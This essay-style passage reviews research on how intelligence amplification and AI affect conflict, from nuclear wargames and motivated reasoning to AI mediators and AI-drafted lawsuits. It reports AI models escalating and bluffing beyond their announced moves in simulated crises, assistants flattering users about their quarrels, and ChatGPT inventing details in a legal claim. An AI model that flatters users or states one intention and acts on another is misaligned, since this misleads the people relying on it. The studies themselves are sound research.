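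Genetic enhancement would work slowly, since the enhanced children would need decades to grow up. A government can adopt new software in months, so a sudden lead in AI is closer to the dangerous case, unless rivals can copy the software just as quickly.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets "compensation" this way, referring to the old European practice in which a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Amplification should be easier to share than land, because a country that passes on a teaching method still has it. Access to AI that runs on the rising state's own computers is less reassuring, since that state can withdraw it at any time.

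Amplification might also increase the reward for striking first, for instance by letting one side disable an opponent's computers without warning. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of further rounds could sustain cooperation in the Warwick experiments, but it can't here, because the victim plays no further rounds. If striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of fighting, no peaceful deal is stable. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages rarely cause wars alone, but that they narrow the bargaining range, making every other problem harder to solve.

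### Fighting over amplification itself

People might also fight over who gets amplified. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that some would try to prevent human intelligence amplification, some to get access to it and some to force it on others, and that amplified people might face persecution. It also suggests that a government might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival amplified its population and refused to share the method.

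Nobody has observed a conflict over access to amplification, but Fearon's theory gives a reason to expect that states would find it hard to bargain over. A state that gives up a valuable fishing ground is poorer, whereas a state that gives up a source of power is also weaker in the next negotiation. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and one of its main reasons was that it could not trust him to stop there. The war that followed was costly for both countries. A state asked to give up amplification, or to accept a smaller share than its neighbour, would have the same worry.

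### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Although perfect reasoners are easy to model, nobody can observe them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, instead observed three capable AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) leading fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

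Every turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced a move and chose their actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

The models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for something milder, games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a lesser strike or warning by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear-level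 move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available options for conceding something.

The models often predicted each other well, but they also bluffed. Claude nearly always did what it had announced in minor moves, but went further than announced in 60 to 70% of its more serious ones. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75%, partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Fearon's problem of hidden resolve therefore arose even though the models could describe it fluently.

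But the rules explain a lot of the aggression. In each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the two sides could not agree on a division and stop. The game therefore had no bargaining range, so it can't show whether able opponents would find one. Payne also reports that every game about a rising and a declining power contained reasoning about acting before it was too late. This fits the theory of preventive war, but the rising side's scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

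Models look much less warlike when they answer separate multiple-choice questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22% of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. But single questions don't let a crisis build up over many turns, so the lower figures don't show that the same models would avoid escalation in a long confrontation.

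Jensen and colleagues also added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the questions. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Leaders who take advice from AI

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI is therefore more likely to influence these decisions by giving advice than by making them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, discuss both AI advice and automated self-defence, in which a machine's response to an attack could start a war. They worry that leaders will defer to an AI adviser because people tend to trust computers, and because a system that writes like a careful human seems to have thought the matter through like one. A leader who simply accepts the AI's recommendation is no better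 able to judge it than before.

Neither Payne's simulations nor the benchmark can show how often this would lead to war. No human leaders took part, so nobody knows whether leaders would have rejected the advice or whether people playing by the same rules would have been more restrained. Payne also ran only 21 games, with models that are no longer the most capable.

The two studies do show that an adviser's caution can depend on details that shouldn't matter, and on pressures that a real crisis would bring. GPT-5.2 seemed safe until it was given a deadline. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese,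 and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English. A government that tested its adviser only on calm, open-ended questions could easily misjudge how cautious it is.

AI advice could still make war less likely in the way the worked example suggests. If two governments consult similar systems about troop numbers, terrain and other public facts, the gap between their forecasts should shrink. It will shrink less if each system also relies on secrets or skews its forecasts toward what its own leader hopes to hear. The effect also depends on how people respond to forecasts they dislike. The best evidence on that comes from political arguments within countries, where millions of people with different loyalties interpret the same facts.

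## Whether better reasoning narrows political disagreement

People often disagree about factual questions even when they can look up the same evidence. Democrats and Republicans, for instance, argue about whether gun laws reduce crime. Cognitive amplification might help people converge on what the evidence supports, or it might make them better at defending their own side.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, trace these predictions to two theories of why people disagree. According to the "science comprehension thesis", many people misread the evidence, so the best reasoners should disagree least. According to the "identity-protective cognition thesis", some beliefs have become signs of membership in a group. One voter's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion the group rejects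 can lose friends or even work. Each person can therefore be better off believing what the group believes, although everyone is worse off if all voters do so. As in the prisoner's dilemma, better reasoning doesn't remove this incentive. If this theory is right, abler people will be better at motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants.

Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become markers of political identity. Americans of both parties agree that antibiotics work against bacteria, for example, and on questions like that Kahan and colleagues expect better reasoning ability simply to make people better informed.

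### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013 Kahan and colleagues tested the two theories on 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with nine questions. Each person then saw the results of an invented experiment, such as this trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

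Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who went without it. Most people still conclude that the cream works, because they compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who didn't, or with the 107 people who got better without it. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream look effective. For the remaining two groups, the numbers described cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The ban appeared to reduce crime in one version and increase it in the other.

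Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. When the problem was about a skin cream, participants' politics made no real difference to their accuracy. Numeracy helped, though mostly among the most numerate. About 75% of the top tenth in numeracy answered correctly, compared with 48% of the whole upper half. When the problem was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

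In the gun-control versions of the problem, the political gap was wider among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. The higher scorers were 45 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it fitted their politics than when it conflicted with them. Among the lower scorers, the gap was 25 points.

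Numeracy widened the gap because it helped people mainly when they liked the answer. It made conservative Republicans 21 points more likely to see that the ban had increased crime, and liberal Democrats 32 points more likely to see that it had reduced crime. When the right answer was unwelcome, the benefits were 3 and 11 points respectively, too small to distinguish from chance. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people accepted the shortcut's answer when they liked it, and worked out the percentages when they didn't.

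The numerate partisans were right more often than less numerate ones when the truth suited their politics, and about as often when it didn't. Numeracy therefore made people more accurate on average but also more divided.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, argues that this mechanism is not motivated reasoning, because motivation affects how much people reason without biasing the reasoning itself. The distinction affects whether amplification would help. If people skew their calculations towards the answer they want, more skill may only make them better at it, but if they just stop checking too early, software that works out the percentages automatically could correct the mistake before they stop.

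The result is also less certain than its fame suggests. The 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points.

### Repeating the experiment

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) report that the gun-ban experiment had by then been successfully repeated four times, including once by Kahan and Peters and once in Australia with climate change as the topic. Connor and colleagues then tried it with 746 mostly British participants, replacing the gun ban with a stricter border policy that might make recent immigrants more or less radical.

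Political outlook again affected how people read the table, but the effect was no larger or smaller among numerate people, so there was no sign that numeracy brought the two sides together. This is weak evidence against the original finding. The researchers could afford less than half their planned sample, and their numeracy test was easy (the average score was 5.4 out of 7), which makes it hard to pick out the very able. All participants had also first spent ten minutes researching the topic online, which may have changed how they reasoned.

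Persson and colleagues published another replication in 2021, registering their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. Later reviewers class its results as mixed. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), which Persson co-wrote, cites a replication, apparently this one, that failed to find that numeracy makes political bias worse.

Kahan and Peters had suggested that replications failed because they used small samples of whoever was available. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to rule this out in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* by recruiting 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had already confirmed that the panel was good enough. Each participant saw the original numbers applied to one of five issues: gun control, health care,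 illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People showed a political bias, reading the table correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the answer was unwelcome (11.0 points for each unit on the researchers' scale) or welcome (11.1 points). On gun control, the political gap was smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), the reverse of the original pattern, though this difference could be chance. Only the tax question produced a pattern similar to the original, and that could be chance too.

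This is the best single test so far, and it is strong evidence against the idea that ability makes political bias worse. But it doesn't fully support the science comprehension thesis, which predicts that the gap shrinks as ability rises, because both lines rose together and stayed about 9 points apart.

Disagreement can fall even when the gap in accuracy stays the same. In the example below, one person from each side sees the same table, and the right answer suits only one of them. The accuracy levels are invented, but the gap is always 9 points.

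| Right when the answer is welcome | Right when it is unwelcome | Pairs who read the table differently |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% | 46% |
| 95% | 86% | 18% |

A large improvement reduces disagreement a lot, but a modest one barely reduces it, because people who are often wrong will often differ whatever their politics. If everyone eventually read such tables perfectly, the gap would have to disappear.

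### How honest reasoners can drift apart

Outside an experiment, people also have to decide which studies to believe, and two careful people can reach different conclusions without any motivated reasoning. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime and Ben is only 10% sure. A research team that neither has heard of reports that bans increase crime. Both think the team has a 50% chance of being competent, in which case its report is true. Otherwise the report is no better than a coin toss.

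Ben expected this result, so his confidence that the team is competent rises from 50% to 64%. Ann thinks a mistake is the more likely explanation, so her confidence in the team falls to 17%. They move slightly closer together on guns, with Ann now 75% sure that bans work and Ben 4% sure.

The same team then reports that a new kind of police training reduces complaints. Ann and Ben were both undecided about whether it does. Ben should now be 82% sure that the training works, and Ann 58%. They agreed before the report and are now 24 points apart, although both followed the rules of probability exactly and neither cared what the answer was. If they had suspected the team of reporting the opposite of the truth, rather than of tossing a coin, Ben would be 90% sure and Ann 10%.

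It is hard to prove that politics distorts people's reasoning without knowing what they already believed. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) point out in *Reasoning about climate change* that most studies of the subject recorded people's party but not their prior beliefs, and the two often differ. In one survey they cite, 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree.

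Bago and colleagues therefore measured both. They asked Americans to judge real arguments for and against the view that humans are warming the planet. Some participants could take as long as they liked. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to keep a pattern of dots in mind while reading, which left them little capacity for careful thought. Because participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, the experiment shows the effect of reasoning more directly than comparing more and less able people would.

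Thinking freely made people's judgements fit better with what they already believed about the climate, but it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers had accounted for those beliefs. Party loyalty may still matter, because it may have shaped the earlier beliefs. The result also doesn't suggest that thinking harder settles disagreements, since someone who reasons carefully from wrong beliefs may become harder to persuade.

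More thought seems to help people judge claims that look suspicious whatever their politics. *Fake news, fast and slow* found that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. Climate science is harder to judge without expert knowledge, so people fall back on what they have heard before. Cognitive amplification might therefore narrow factual disagreement only if people also get information from sources both sides have reason to trust.

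### People who check their first answer

Some people can solve a hard problem but rarely bother to question their first thought. Psychologists use easy trick questions to measure the habit of questioning it, which they call cognitive reflection. In one that Connor and colleagues used, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are in now. Many people think "first", but the answer is second.

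Reflection matters here because amplification might change how often people check their answers as well as how well they work them out. Recent studies disagree about how reflection affects political bias. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people in the UK rate nearly 5,000 news messages. Participants favoured messages that suited their views, on political and non-political topics alike. On political topics, more reflective people were probably a little less biased. An earlier summary of the same study, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), put the odds at 20 to 1 that reflection goes with less bias rather than more, though the researchers think the link is probably small. They also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, but those results were inconclusive.

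*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports contrary evidence from the combined data of earlier studies and from new experiments in the United States and Greece. More reflective people showed more political bias when they judged "hard" news about policy, but not when they judged "soft" news such as sensational human-interest stories. In the combined data, they were also better at telling true stories from false ones, though this didn't hold consistently in the new experiments. More reflective people could therefore be both more accurate and more partisan, as could more numerate people in Kahan's experiment.

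Neither study is conclusive, and the evidence on numeracy is also still incomplete. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at distinguishing the results of two invented climate studies, but it was unclear whether they were less inclined to favour the result that matched their own attitude.

Simply encouraging people to deliberate may not help much. Ludwig and Sommer (2024), in *Mindsets and politically motivated reasoning about fake news*, tried to put participants in a more deliberative frame of mind before showing them headlines. Participants accepted more of the headlines that favoured their own side, whichever frame of mind they were in.

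### Ability and dislike of the other side

People can agree on the facts and still detest each other. The evidence on affective polarization, the hostility between supporters of opposing parties, is less encouraging than the evidence on how people interpret data tables.

*Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) uses data from two national surveys, conducted in 2012 and 2016, with a total of 9,035 Americans. Participants took a ten-word vocabulary test, which correlates strongly with general intelligence, and rated their feelings toward more than 20 groups, such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Separate samples of Americans judged how liberal or conservative each group was.

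The researchers used these data to estimate how much colder people feel towards a group at the far end of the other side than towards a group at the far end of their own. The table shows this difference in thermometer points for people one standard deviation below and above the average vocabulary score.

| | Lower ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2012 | 12 | 38 |
| Liberals, 2016 | 30 | 51 |
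| Conservatives, 2012 | 34 | 44 |
| Conservatives, 2016 | 34 | 33 |

Among liberals, higher ability was associated with a larger difference, by 26 points in 2012 and 21 points in 2016. Among conservatives, it was associated with a difference 10 points larger in 2012 and essentially no change in 2016. The standardized association was modest even among liberals (0.13 in both years), and among conservatives it was 0.04 in 2012 and practically zero in 2016.

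People with higher cognitive ability rated groups about as warmly on average as everyone else did, but the gap between their ratings of political allies and opponents was larger. Someone who doesn't know what a group stands for has little reason to dislike it, and Cassario and colleagues suggest that people with higher ability know more about politics and so have a better idea of who is on which side.

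If that is the reason, amplification could increase hostility simply by making people better informed about their opponents. But the explanation should apply equally to conservatives, and in 2016 it didn't. This may be partly because more able respondents tended to feel somewhat warmer towards liberal groups and colder towards conservative ones, which would widen the gap between liberals' ratings of the two sides and narrow it for conservatives. Less able respondents might also have filled in the thermometers more carelessly, making their ratings of the two sides less distinct, but this too should have affected both liberals and conservatives.

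The political climate may matter about as much as ability does. Among lower-scoring liberals, the difference grew by 18 points between 2012 and 2016, nearly as much as the gap between lower and higher scorers in either year. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked about different groups.

Cassario and colleagues then ran the same kind of analysis on cognitive reflection, using 3,498 visitors to a research website. This part was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers saw the data. Reflection made no difference beyond what chance could easily produce. Among liberals, the preference for their own side's groups was 0.38 for less reflective people and 0.41 for more reflective people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among conservatives, the figures were 0.17 and 0.14.

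That contrast is surprising because people who score well on one kind of test usually score well on the other. The website's visitors were not a representative sample. They also mostly chose between pairs of groups instead of rating one at a time, but the researchers checked a smaller set of single ratings and again found no link. Perhaps knowing more about politics increases dislike while checking one's first answer does not. If so, training people to reflect would be less likely to increase hostility than teaching them who supports what, though nobody has tested this directly.

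### Facts, values and loyalties

Better reasoning can help people agree on facts, but it gives them no obvious reason to share the same priorities. Suppose two voters agree that a handgun ban would prevent 50 murders a year. One supports the ban for that reason, while the other opposes it because he thinks the right to carry a weapon is worth more. Neither has made a mistake. Kahan and colleagues similarly note that citizens who accept the same facts will still have to make value judgements.

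Better reasoning might even increase disagreement about policy. *From political to democratic sophistication* (Steinmetz and Asbrock, 2025) reviews research finding that politically sophisticated people, meaning those with well-organised political knowledge, apply their values more consistently. An egalitarian and a libertarian who each hold a mix of opinions picked up from friends and television probably agree on a few policies by accident. If both think their principles through, some of that agreement will disappear. They might also discover that their different principles support the same policy on other issues, so the net effect isn't obvious. The paper also reports evidence that everyone draws on core values to some extent, which limits how much difference sophistication can make.

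Facts and values are hard to separate in practice, because people often defend a value by disputing a fact. Someone who dislikes regulation may find it easier to doubt the climate data than to say that freedom matters more than the damage from climate change. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) discuss the idea that the specific attitudes people state are based on their worldview and identity. More information often changes little if it doesn't address these. It may be easier to interest a religious conservative in climate policy by talking about protecting God's creation than by criticising capitalism.

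Kahan and colleagues likewise conclude that better science education won't end these conflicts, and that the remedy is to stop facts from becoming signs of loyalty. Later replications weaken their reason for thinking that education could make the conflicts worse, but the 9-point bias in Stagnaro's sample was no smaller among more numerate people. Connor and colleagues prefer to work with loyalty itself, by encouraging people to make accuracy part of their identity and take pride in it. People who did so would be embarrassed to take a lazy shortcut in their reasoning, even one that favoured their own party.

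The evidence so far suggests that amplification would make people better at judging facts, including some facts they would rather not accept, and would narrow factual disagreement most where the sides trust the same sources. It gives much less reason to expect people to agree about values or to like their opponents more.

Like the cooperation experiments, the studies of numeracy, reflection and vocabulary compare people who already differed in ability, so their friends, jobs and sources of news could also explain differences in how they treat the other side. Bago and colleagues did change how much people reasoned, but only by restricting their reasoning for less than a minute at a time. None of these studies tested whether raising people's ability changes their politics. The closest test would be to give some people a capable AI assistant and others none. Researchers have begun to run such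 experiments, including some on whether conversations with AI can reduce political hostility.

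## What AI assistants do to personal quarrels and political hostility

More than a billion people use AI assistants, and many ask them for advice about other people. These assistants have come closer than anything since mass schooling to amplifying nearly everyone's thinking. Researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants but not to different levels of intelligence, so these experiments give better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of numeracy and cooperation. But in most of them, people had only one short conversation, usually with a model that is now outdated.

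### Flattery and the willingness to make up

A man who has shouted at his sister might ask a chatbot whether he was wrong. If it assures him that his anger was understandable, he may never apologise. AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects quarrels.

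Researchers gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would blame them, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table compares participants whose AI endorsed their actions with those whose AI criticised them.

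| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Both effects were smaller for real quarrels, presumably because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about invented ones. In these quarrels, flattery raised people's belief that they had been right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair by about half a point. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source detectably changed the effect, so warning people that they are talking to a machine probably won't protect them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised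 or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

These figures don't show that consulting an AI makes people less forgiving than consulting nobody. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers measured people's intentions but didn't track what happened to the relationships afterwards. Some of the people in the live chat may also have been in the right.

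Flattery could do more damage when both sides get it. If two people who are divorcing each consult an assistant that agrees with them, each will expect to do better in court, and by Fearon's bargaining logic there may no longer be a settlement both would accept. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is the information someone in a quarrel most often lacks.

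Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the adviser that gave them. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### AI as a mediator or a coach

An assistant that hears both sides has less reason to flatter one of them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 Americans each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt. An AI model played the buyer, who claimed that the seller had sent the wrong shirt. The two sides had posted bad reviews of each other and had to negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator.

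The AI mediator calmed the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after it intervened, and did not fall significantly in the other two groups. But another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human judgements only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear.

The AI mediator also suggested trades much more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The buyer cared most about the refund, while some sellers cared more about getting the bad review removed, so both could gain if the seller paid and the buyer withdrew the review. When the two sides had different priorities, people with an AI mediator seemed to reach more valuable outcomes, though this result was borderline.

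It is less clear that mediation ended more disputes. Negotiations broke down in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Reliably testing the gap between the AI and human mediators would take more than 300 disputes in each group, and this study had about 50. The human mediators were also untrained and recruited online. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side had said it cared about most, which people in a real dispute often hide.

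Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, built a chat app that coaches couples while they argue. It holds back an aggressive message and suggests a gentler one, and it can help each partner work out what both of them feel and need. Chan and colleagues deliberately avoided making the AI a referee, because couples may then compete for its approval. In a trial with 18 couples, a version with a warm, detailed style worked best in simulated arguments, changing both what people wrote and how they thought about the conflict. In real arguments, a plainer version had advantages because it took less mental effort to use. The trial was too small to show whether such an app would help most people.

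### Agents that bargain for their owners

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) goes further and proposes letting AI agents negotiate on people's behalf. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time, effort or money. Seb Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

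Suppose your neighbour would pay up to $30 to play the drums this evening, and you would pay up to $50 for quiet. If your neighbour has the right to play, you could pay them $40 not to, and you would each be $10 better off. But if finding each other, haggling and enforcing the deal costs $25 worth of time and embarrassment, the deal isn't worth making, so your neighbour plays and you resent it. An AI agent that knows your preferences and can bargain at a cost of a few cents would make the deal possible.

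Krier imagines millions of such bargains. A delivery lorry's agent could pay a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route. The fee could drop to zero for someone on the way to hospital. Ten thousand residents could negotiate with a factory after forming a coalition almost instantly, instead of spending months organising as they would now.

Easier bargaining doesn't settle who starts with which rights. If you have a right to quiet, your neighbour would have to offer you at least $50 and won't, so the evening is quiet either way, but you keep your $40. People would still have a reason to fight over the starting rights, which Krier leaves to existing law and democratic politics. A poor family might also accept pollution for little money because it needs the income, even with an agent as good as the factory's.

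Holdouts are another problem, because if a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each can demand an absurd price. Krier suggests that owners privately enter the least they would accept and that software combine these figures into a single offer, to remove the incentive to exaggerate. This works less well than the essay implies, because if everyone must agree and everyone gets the same price, that price has to satisfy the most demanding owner, who can still gain by asking for more. Krier's second remedy, taxing people on the value they claim, discourages exaggeration more directly.

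The scheme also needs courts to enforce the bargains. Krier accepts that the scheme can't stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, and that rulers can break their promises because no higher authority can hold them to a contract.

Nobody has tested bargaining of this kind on a whole neighbourhood. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme on such agents for the British research agency ARIA. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that the results will depend on how capable the agents are and whether they can work across rival platforms. If one side has a much better agent, the weaker side may distrust any deal it is offered, much as players in Lambrecht's experiment cooperated less when they could see a gap in ability.

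### Lawsuits that cost less to write

More people are suing without a lawyer as AI makes legal arguments easier to produce. For about two decades, people without lawyers brought roughly 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the number of these suits rose by about half, from 27,370 in 2023 to 41,490 in 2025.

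AI is probably responsible for much of this increase. It is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where a complaint mainly requires a clear account of what happened, and is nearly absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026, and it had wrongly flagged only one of 800 documents written before capable chatbots existed. But everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no similar group without access for comparison.

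The number of people suing without lawyers can increase without much growth in total lawsuits. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compares average quarterly filings in federal courts before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cases brought without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423, but all civil cases rose only 3%, from 36,697 to 37,765, because cases brought by lawyers declined slightly. Cohen-Sasson finds no clear sign that people were replacing their lawyers with AI.

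Even so, courts have more paperwork. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers were producing about two and a half times as many records per court in their first 180 days as before AI. Each record is a motion, reply or order that somebody has to deal with. The increase is partly due to a rise in the number of these cases, but Shah and Levy conclude that more was also happening within each one. The other side pays for this too. An employers' law firm found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025 (Strom 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

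The clearest growth in the total number of disputes is at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal where employees can challenge a dismissal. It handled about 30,000 matters in a typical year until 2023 and 45,000 in 2024–25 (ACS, *AI floods Fair Work claims*). It received 44,039 claims in the ten months to the end of April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year (The Nightly, *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*). Unfair dismissal claims are up 41%, and one type of dispute about workplace rights is up 135% (QLS Proctor, *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit*, 2026).

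The tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, attributes the increase mainly to generative AI. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* describes how he asked ChatGPT to prepare an unfair dismissal claim. It produced an application and a witness statement in under ten minutes. It also invented parts of the story and suggested how much compensation to expect. Hatcher also sees a benefit, because a dismissed employee can learn within minutes that the tribunal exists and what it can do.

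### More disputes and more justice

Making claims easier to argue can help people with good claims even if it brings in many more bad ones. Suppose 400 workers each believe their employer owes them $2,000. A hundred have strong claims, with an 80% chance of winning, and 300 have weak ones, with a 15% chance. Half of each group can write a claim themselves, which takes time and worry they value at $500. The other half would need a $2,000 lawyer.

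A strong claim is worth $1,600 on average and a weak one $300, so only the 50 people who have strong claims and write well will file. An AI assistant then cuts everyone's cost of filing to $200, which is less than the average weak claim is worth, so all 400 people file.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 50 | 400 |
| Workers with strong claims who win | 40 | 80 |
| Workers with weak claims who win | 0 | 45 |
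| Claims that fail | 10 | 320 − 45 = 275 |
| Share of claims that succeed | 80% | 31% |

Twice as many workers with strong claims now get their money. But there are eight times as many disputes, and most of the new ones fail. The difficulty of filing used to keep out weak claims, as well as good claims by people who couldn't write well or afford help. Employers who know that any worker can file a claim may also take more care to pay what they owe, which would prevent some disputes.

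This gain depends on the tribunal's capacity. If it can hear only 100 cases a year, the 400 claims create a four-year queue, and a worker with a strong claim may give up or accept a poor offer. Governments can hire more tribunal staff, but in the United States only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships.

The American figures fit the pessimistic part of this example better than the optimistic part. Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped draft. These complaints cited more law than others filed by people without lawyers, and more often came from people with no earlier filing in the sample. But courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others, and the people who filed them won no more often.

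This doesn't show that using AI weakens a case, because many of these people might not have sued without it and so would have had no chance of winning. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that people suing without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. If that rate still held, the 14,000 extra suits in 2025 compared with 2023 would have produced somewhat under 600 extra winners and about 13,500 extra losers. Whether the extra suits did more good than harm depends on what the winners got and how much of a burden the losing cases put on everyone. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also suggests that Shah and Levy's data may contain good news about people reaching court without lawyers. One such litigant, who speaks English as a second language, calls AI a "game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike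 In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

Australia is now trying to keep the benefit and reduce the harm. Since October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare documents for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose it and check the content (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). A bill introduced in June would let the Commission decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims (Rose, 2026, *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*). Restricting these claimants looks better targeted than raising fees, which would again keep out poor people with good claims.

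### Talking politics with a chatbot

Conversations with AI can reduce political hostility, but the effects measured so far are small and mostly short-lived. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and state their view. Each participant then talked briefly with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

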